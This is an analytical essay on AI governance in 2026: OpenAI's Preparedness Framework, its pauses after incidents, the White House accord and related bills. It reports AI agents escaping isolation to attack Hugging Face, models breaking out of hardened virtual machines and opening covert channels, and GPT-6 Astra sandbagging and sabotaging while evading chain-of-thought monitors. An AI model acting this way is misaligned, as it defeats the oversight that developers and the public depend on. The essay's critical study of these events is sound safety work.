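The Safety Advisory Group has to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't define that phrase. It says staff should set a standard of effectiveness for each safeguard and suggests evidence they could use, such as how often expert attackers succeed and how quickly the company fixes a newly discovered weakness. It doesn't give even an example of a passing score, whereas Meta gives illustrative refusal rates.

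The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. Company leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms, choose its chair, and can decide without waiting for its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

SaferAI complained that many companies did not make clear who makes the final decision. OpenAI does, but the people who want to release the product choose the members of the group that assesses its risk. If the two groups disagree, only the board can stop the release.

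### When a competitor is less careful

A competitor might release a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that type of danger, but only if it has rigorously confirmed what the competitor did and meets three conditions:

- It judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
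- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to support that claim.

The public acknowledgement is valuable because outsiders could challenge OpenAI's reasoning. The duty to remain safer than the competitor may still permit a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attackers and a competitor's stop 20%. OpenAI's could fall to 30% and still be more protective. If every developer followed the same rule, they could all end up just above the least careful one. The main protection is therefore the first condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase risk, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it is met.

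Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when none of these conditions applies. In judging whether safeguards are sufficient, the Safety Advisory Group always considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. A competitor's carelessness could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements, and so without public acknowledgement.

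### What the 2026 framework adds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three risk tiers. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the second and third tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. For loss of control, a second-tier model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection in many kinds of test. A third-tier model outperforms the best experts, and people monitoring it can't reliably tell whether it is escaping their control.

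OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It lists no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks is often better handled by monitoring a model after release. The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI failed to publish tiers for its new models is therefore weaker for manipulation than for the other three dangers.

OpenAI judges residual risk by considering how likely and how large the harm would be, and whether its safeguards are proportionate. It will not deploy a model if the residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". OpenAI does not specify those levels in the document, so the rule is as circular as Google DeepMind's.

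OpenAI also says it adds "appropriate safety margins". For example, it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain tests, but OpenAI describes a past practice and does not quite promise to follow it every time. It also doesn't say how large a margin should be, or how much extra protection a safeguard needs to allow for measurement error.

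The most useful addition is that OpenAI must record in writing why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. For example, if OpenAI relied on monitors to catch dangerous behaviour, it should reconsider its decision if there is evidence that a model could evade them. For models that EU law covers, OpenAI must update its report when the basis for accepting the risk has materially weakened. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update.

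| Question | What OpenAI has written down | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model dangerous? | Descriptions of abilities, and indicative test scores | Which scores to choose, and how much weight to give them |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | The contents of the report and the kinds of evidence to consider | What "sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable" mean |
| How much room is there for error? | A practice of assuming the worst when a threshold can't be ruled out | The size of the margin |
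| May OpenAI do less because of a competitor? | Three conditions for formally lowering its requirements | What counts as a meaningful increase in risk |
| Who accepts the risk? | The chief executive or a designated person, subject to reversal by the board | When the board should step in |

### How OpenAI chooses its test scores

OpenAI's numerical thresholds also depend partly on opinion. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, describes four tests for Critical biological ability. In one, the model had to predict how mutations would change the function of a human protein. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing the number was difficult. The highest-scoring version of Astra it tested reached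 0.40.

Astra stayed on the safe side of the threshold in all four tests. It came closest in predicting which altered viral shells would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI gives no rule for deciding whether that gap is wide enough to rule out Critical ability. It calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them.

Tests can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI retired an older test in which the model had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. Some earlier versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test software, which included "single_true", that there was only one right answer. Asking experts to set the threshold would not have fixed that problem.

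### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and California is now suing OpenAI over the incident. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents were in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

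The Preparedness Framework was poorly suited to preventing this. OpenAI measures danger by testing models with few safeguards, and in this case the test itself caused the harm. The framework also applies its strictest development rules only to models rated Critical. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so those rules did not apply to the agents that escaped.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring had also missed some tests and training runs in which models could use tools. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly models that staff used inside the company and its most advanced reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

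Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August.

OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model before Astra. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI's framework had not required these safeguards. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost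 of running the monitored models.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On 7 August, while still dealing with the incident, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It made the announcement within a day of reaching that conclusion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The announcement fits the practice of assuming the worst when the evidence is unclear.

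The framework called for OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI instead paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported this partial pause as the slowdown the framework required.

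OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had now specified the safeguards, so work that met them could continue. But it wrote the standard while it had a valuable model waiting, which is when a company has the strongest reason to choose a standard it can meet. On 18 August it said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would revise the document. In the 2025 framework, it had expected to do this before any model reached the Critical threshold.

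On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack that took control of the computer. In the same announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It released the model two days later, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these limits would also hinder some legitimate security work.

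### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI could point to improvements in Astra. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Sol tried to attack the systems in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

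These results show that Astra behaves better than Sol, with the share of tricks that worked falling from 41% to 8.5%. But the residual risk also depends on how much damage Astra could do. As a hypothetical example, if a successful attacker could do five times as much damage with Astra as with Sol, the expected harm would be about the same. Attackers can also keep trying. If each of 20 attempts independently had an 8.5% chance of success, there would be an 83% chance that at least one succeeded.

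Real attackers would face further obstacles, including separate systems that screen requests, and OpenAI had deliberately chosen difficult prompts. The actual risk may therefore be much lower than the risk calculated here. But OpenAI published no estimate of the remaining risk, so nobody outside the company can compare it with any limit.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed the most troubling evidence, that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

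That weakens both halves of the decision, because a model that can hide its abilities may score below a capability threshold it has crossed, and one that can evade monitors makes an important safeguard less reliable. OpenAI replied that it had mostly seen this behaviour when it asked the model for it, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. A model that rarely tries to misbehave may well be safer even if it could hide misbehaviour better. But the tests behind OpenAI's comparison might also miss a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of these limitations and added that seeing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

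OpenAI defended the release of Astra by pointing to its own safeguards, and its announcements do not invoke the clause on competitors. The company also disclosed an unfavorable result, but its rules included no way to show how much that result should matter.

### The second pause and the new reviews

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that chief executive Sam Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers. The discussion followed resignations and public warnings from former researchers. An agreement with competitors looked difficult to reach.

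Nine days later, OpenAI voluntarily paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had restarted its largest training run 23 days earlier on the basis that its new security requirements were in place, but those requirements had not kept every research model offline.

OpenAI then had its strongest models attack its defences to find the remaining weaknesses. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models escaped from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to contain them. They also found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. It is better to discover such flaws in a planned exercise, but OpenAI had been relying on this kind of protection.

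On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI said developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that these documents eventually become full safety cases. It calls this goal "an aspirational north star" because AI systems develop unexpected abilities and are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents.

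A safety case for training would fill a gap in the old framework, which mostly required a company to defend its safeguards before release. It would also require OpenAI to set out its whole argument, so that critics could find the weakest step. But it wouldn't by itself settle how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI might soundly argue that a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and that risk may still be too high for anyone to start the run.

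On 18 November OpenAI brought the new measures together in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage.

- In research, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).
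- Before staff can use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and it then monitors the model closely.
- At release, the safeguards also have to deal with misuse by large numbers of people.

A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output in any research job. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that this takes 35 seconds from the decision to intervene. That is a great improvement if stopping jobs was the slow part, but the time people take to decide may matter far more, because the rules OpenAI described in August allowed up to an hour between the system detecting a problem and staff having to act. Automatic stopping avoids that delay if the monitors detect the problem.

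The two pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept delay and expense for safety, because no law or competitor forced it to stop. In both cases, though, it paused after a failure and decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

### Disagreement inside OpenAI

The Preparedness Framework lets employees help hold OpenAI to its rules, which works only if they believe they can object safely. Any employee can report a possible violation, and staff can ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

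On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

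Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can raise a legitimate concern and still mishandle confidential material. OpenAI has good reason to protect secrets that would help thieves or competitors, but an outside evaluator needs some information that the company would prefer to keep private. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, the Safety Advisory Group may hear fewer objections, whether or not the original decision was justified.

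Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

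The employees may be wrong, and those with the most serious doubts are probably the most willing to talk to reporters. But the employees have seen evidence that outsiders have not. Some were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would protect the public from misuse but do much less to prevent accidents. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from models that OpenAI was testing internally. Anthropic also said in its response that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

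### A proposal to limit capability

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise over time, but at each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

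The proposal is partly a response to competition between developers. OpenAI argues that a developer holding back alone can fall behind competitors, and says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. If the same limits applied to everyone, no company could use a careless competitor as a reason to lower its safeguards. OpenAI also supports mandatory national safety rules, but intends to work with other developers on shared standards "with or without government support".

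OpenAI wants the first safety check to concern how well people can monitor a model. However, it has not said where the first limit would be, what a developer would have to show to pass, who would review the evidence or who could require a pause (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

To decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using **perplexity**, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each word that actually comes next. (In practice it works with pieces of words.) Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities:

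perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a model that gave every actual word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

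The measure takes little compute to calculate and gives a single number that improves fairly smoothly as models grow, whereas many tests of specific skills quickly become too easy. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is especially serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company near the limit could therefore stop improving its model's predictions and put its effort into reinforcement learning, the stage of training that OpenAI had paused in August because of the dangers.

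Perplexity also contains no information about safeguards. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how likely they are to deceive their developers, or in what tools they can use. At most, developers could use perplexity to decide when to carry out a safety review, and they would still need a separate criterion for the review itself.

### How a capability limit differs from the state of the art

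In its 2026 framework, OpenAI promises to keep the document in line with the state of the art and to use state-of-the-art tests. But it separately asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so using the best available methods is not automatically enough.

Altman and Brockman's proposal would make the same distinction for the whole industry. The second company in the earlier example would pass a state-of-the-art test because it had the best safeguards available. Under a capability limit, however, it should have to wait until someone invented adequate safeguards before building a more powerful model.

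That difference depends on what "adequate" means. If developers considered safeguards adequate whenever nobody could do better, the two rules would be the same. OpenAI described Astra as its best-aligned model and gave it stronger safeguards than any model before it, but Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It might have passed a test based on the best current practice, but it would have failed a rule that a more capable model must be at least as easy to monitor as the last one.

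## The White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles of 2026

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes Washington at the time as "searching for a federal approach". By early August the government had a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House to settle it, but did not publish it. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

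Their complaint is understandable, because a company that was not involved can't prepare for tests it has never seen or tell whether officials are treating it the same way as OpenAI. The public is even worse off, because it can't judge whether a company has kept to a framework it can't read. Officials have some reason to hide the questions in a weapons test, since a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on purpose. But that doesn't explain why they would hide the rules on which models the government tests, when it tests them and what happens after a bad result.

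### The four commitments of the September accord

Eight weeks later, on 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed a public commitment called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is two pages long, one of which holds the signatures.

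Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
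2. **An internal team.** The company empowers a team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside assessment.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

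The accord goes further than the White House list of 2023 in two respects. In 2023, companies promised mainly to test models and report on them. The accord also covers who checks the work, and it covers training. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during training, or at least before any release. According to Mascellino, three of the signatories (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) had disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems they should not have. OpenAI signed while it was still pausing work on its most capable models for a similar reason.

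The promise about hacking is unusually strict because it commits companies to a result. They agreed to ensure that their models don't hack, so one more escape would arguably break the promise however hard the company had tried to prevent it.

The accord also tries to fix a real weakness, the lack of internal audit that SaferAI found in most companies' frameworks. But an internal team also needs enough authority that executives take its warnings seriously. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the people at OpenAI who noticed the danger could not make the company act on it.

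### Who signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had accepted the 2023 commitments. Only five of the 16 companies that made those commitments joined the accord.

A White House statement in December lists SpaceX in place of xAI. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI earlier in 2026, so the two names refer to the same AI developer and the number of signatories has not changed.

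The White House announced no way of enforcing the accord, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading claims by businesses.

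A company that ignores the accord could still violate California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls against bioweapons when no audit had taken place, the state's attorney general could sue. The penalty would be for the false statement, so a company that skipped the audit and said nothing about it would be at less legal risk.

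### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. The White House published dates on 3 December, after the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five deadlines. The table below matches them to the four commitments.

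| Commitment | What each company should do | Deadline | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | How soon the controls must work |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for them in place | 31 January 2027 | How high the minimum is |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can delay a launch |
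| Outside assessment | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | What the committee must see first |

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, as the Paris deadline did for the Seoul commitments. By New Year's Day, outsiders should be able to see whether six companies have each announced a roadmap. The other December deadlines may be harder to check, because a company can form a team or hire an auditor without telling anyone.

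The monitoring team may also provide less oversight than the accord suggested. In September the second layer was a team that checks whether the controls work, but in December it became a team "to monitor model safety", a job the signatories could say their existing safety staff already do. A company could then meet the deadline by renaming its current team, without anyone new checking that team's work.

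The dates are also in an awkward order. Companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need any standards for that auditor to use. The board committee should then meet by the end of January, when the standards may be days old and the audit may have barely begun, so directors could easily have no information except what the company's own staff tell them. And since companies only "aim" to hold this meeting, a company whose committee first met in March would not clearly have broken a promise.

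No company has a deadline for finishing an audit. An auditor could start work in January 2027 and still be working when the company replaces the model under review. One remedy is to repeat tests at fixed intervals. The American accountants' institute AICPA and the American AI certifier AIUC recently announced a joint scheme that combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

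### What the auditor would audit against

Under the accord, an AI auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company itself decides what the controls are intended to do. In a financial audit, by contrast, the auditor checks the company's books against accounting rules that the company did not write.

In the earlier worked example, the second company's safeguards cut the risk by 95%, which still left it at twice the limit. If the company had aimed for a 95% cut, an auditor could test the safeguards thoroughly, find that they worked as intended and write an accurate, favourable report, even though the risk was over the limit.

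The accord does not set an acceptable level of residual risk. It has no numerical limit, no capability threshold and no required success rate for safeguards. Each signatory keeps its existing criterion for judging this risk, and the criteria at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still allow those companies to take careless competitors into account.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release two weeks before the signing. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers.

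Shared standards would be a clear improvement, because an auditor could fail a company for not meeting a standard it had not written alone. But the six companies would write the standards together, and each could block whatever it found too expensive. They might end up with a list of things all six already do. Such a list would be weaker than the state of the art as the EU code defines it, and it would still not settle how much risk may remain.

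Auditors need tests that work as well as good standards. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If OpenAI's own researchers could not always tell when GPT-6 Astra was hiding its abilities, an outside auditor with less time and access would be unlikely to do better.

### Who chooses and pays

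The signatories choose their auditors and presumably pay them, since under the December statement they do the hiring. The White House named no approved firms. Listed companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, but the law restricts what other business those accountants can do with them, and a regulator inspects the accountants' work. Auditors under the accord face no comparable restrictions or inspections.

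Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, considers the accord's main gap to be that it does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what makes them independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls under review, or agree a scope so narrow that it left out the largest risks. Customers could then mistake a limited finding for approval of the whole system.

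Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit their own work to independent review. Desai also warns against making the process too expensive for smaller developers.

Schellman sells this kind of assessment, so Desai stands to gain from rules that favour accredited firms. The argument is still sound, because buyers who can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one have little reason to pay for the thorough one. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a second auditor says that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

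The wording leaves companies a lot of room, as Anthropic's choices show. Ten days before the accord, Anthropic picked the consultancy Accenture for outside safety evaluations (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). In October it also gave six people from METR, the non-profit that had reviewed its risk reports, access to its offices, hardware and internal tools. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand (Neely, 2026, *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*).

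The METR arrangement is much stronger than anything in the accord. A signatory could satisfy the third commitment with a private report from a firm that hoped to win more of its business.

### What outsiders learn, and who can stop a release

According to the accord, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But the reports go to the board committee, and companies did not promise to publish the auditor's findings, send them to the government or reveal what the auditor had left out. The public would therefore have to base its confidence on the fact that an audit took place.

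The accord provides for less disclosure than some existing practice. Anthropic publishes its risk reports, with redactions, and signatories to the EU code send the AI Office a report on each model. The accord gives American officials who want to compare the six audits no right to see any of them.

The accord doesn't give anyone the power to block a release either. If an auditor reports a serious flaw, the internal team and the board committee must make sure the company fixes it, but the company doesn't have to delay the release until it does. Suppose an auditor discovers a week before launch that a company's monitoring misses half of its models' attempts to break out of a test. The company could launch on schedule, fix the monitoring over the following months and truthfully say that it had dealt with the problem.

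A board can already overrule its executives, so the fourth commitment mostly affects what information directors receive. That could matter a lot at Meta, where senior executives can approve the release of a high-risk model without a board vote. It matters less at OpenAI, whose board already has a Safety and Security Committee. At either company, a critical outside report would help directors who want to delay a profitable product, but an auditor's finding that everything was "operating as intended" would weaken their position.

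### The argument over self-policing

Supporters can fairly say that there was no alternative to the accord at the time. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that technological progress had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that agreement was "elusive". The six companies accepted outside audits within about ten weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

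Huang, one of the signatories, told reporters that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" and that developers were "moving together as one". Acting together would help with the problem of careless competitors, but companies could rely on one another only if the accord specified what their controls must achieve. Microsoft, Amazon and every developer outside the United States are also free to ignore the accord.

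Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. The accord does little to change this, since a company that released a dangerous model first would still win the customers, and people outside the company would still suffer most of the harm.

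Trump defended self-policing partly on the practical grounds that such complex models are very hard for an outsider to examine. This is a reasonable concern, but it applies as much to the outside auditors the accord relies on as to government inspectors.

The people involved disagree about what they signed. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, and Amodei has argued for slowing the development of the most advanced models. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as treating the job as done. The disagreement matters because the accord leaves open whether a law should follow. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but they didn't say what would make it sensible or who would propose it.

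### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would replace at least part of this self-regulation. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. The same week, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules that would apply recent and pending state laws nationally.

By 4 December 2026 there were three major proposals, which Transformer described that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

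| Proposal | Main difference from the accord | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | A regulator could block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | A discussion draft with one Republican backer; most measures would take 18 months to start |

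The MONITOR Act would do the most to change who accepts the residual risk. An official who has to approve or refuse a model needs some idea of how much risk is too much. A company that disagreed would have to argue with that official rather than with its own staff. The SAFE AI Act would instead make a company liable for some of the harm its models cause, which would give it a reason to keep reducing risk even if nobody sets a limit.

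None of these proposals is law, and their prospects are poor in the short term. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump also opposes federal legislation on AI and can veto it. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, the least demanding of the three on safety standards, so at least one signatory of the accord is willing to accept a regulator.

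Meanwhile, people are asking the courts to impose some liability. Plaintiffs in a class action accuse OpenAI of breaking a computer-fraud law through the attack on Hugging Face, and their lawyers argue that the company is to blame even if its agents acted on their own.

### The Dumfries House Principles

On 17 September 2026, twelve days before the accord, King Charles hosted a meeting of AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland, the headquarters of his charity, the King's Foundation. They considered whether they could all support a set of principles for AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that promotes discussion between Europe and North America, then ran confidential talks. It published the ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December, and the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace to mark their publication.

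A private foundation published the Dumfries House Principles, and they are not a government instrument. People from government attended the September meeting, along with technology companies and civil society (D'Cruz, 2026, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*), but the King was acting as the founding president of a charity. No minister asked companies to comply, so the principles are not a voluntary commitment in the same sense as the White House and Seoul promises.

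The principles are much broader than the accord. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) summarises their main themes:

- AI is an essential engine of human progress, and it should serve both people and the environment.
- Developers should show prudence at the frontier, meaning with the most advanced systems.
- Humans should remain accountable. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that this applies to the decisions with the greatest consequences.
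- AI should create opportunities in work and education.
- People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.

An auditor of safety controls would never consider these questions. A company could have excellent monitoring and still use a great deal of energy, or put many people out of work while its shareholders took the gains. But the principles are about as hard to test as the ones Fujitsu and OKI published in 2019. For example, a developer could say it had been prudent whether it delayed a model for a week or a year.

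The principles also do not set a level of acceptable residual risk. The Ditchley Foundation says its aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", and it hopes instead to express values and limits that people can use to judge their choices. "Prudence" might be a starting point for a limit, but somebody would have to decide what chance of disaster a prudent company would accept.

It is unclear which companies, if any, have committed to the principles. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper the New Statesman, reports that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to them. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) says that powerful AI companies signed them, but KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) found no confirmed signatories. The Ditchley Foundation itself says only that people from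 Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed to the text.

The foundation ran the talks, so its wording is the safest guide to the companies' role. Helping to write a document is a weaker commitment than signing it. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, said that the company welcomed the principles, which is not a promise to follow them. Microsoft and Amazon took part in the foundation's talks but did not join the White House accord, so they are associated only with the Dumfries House Principles, which ask for less.

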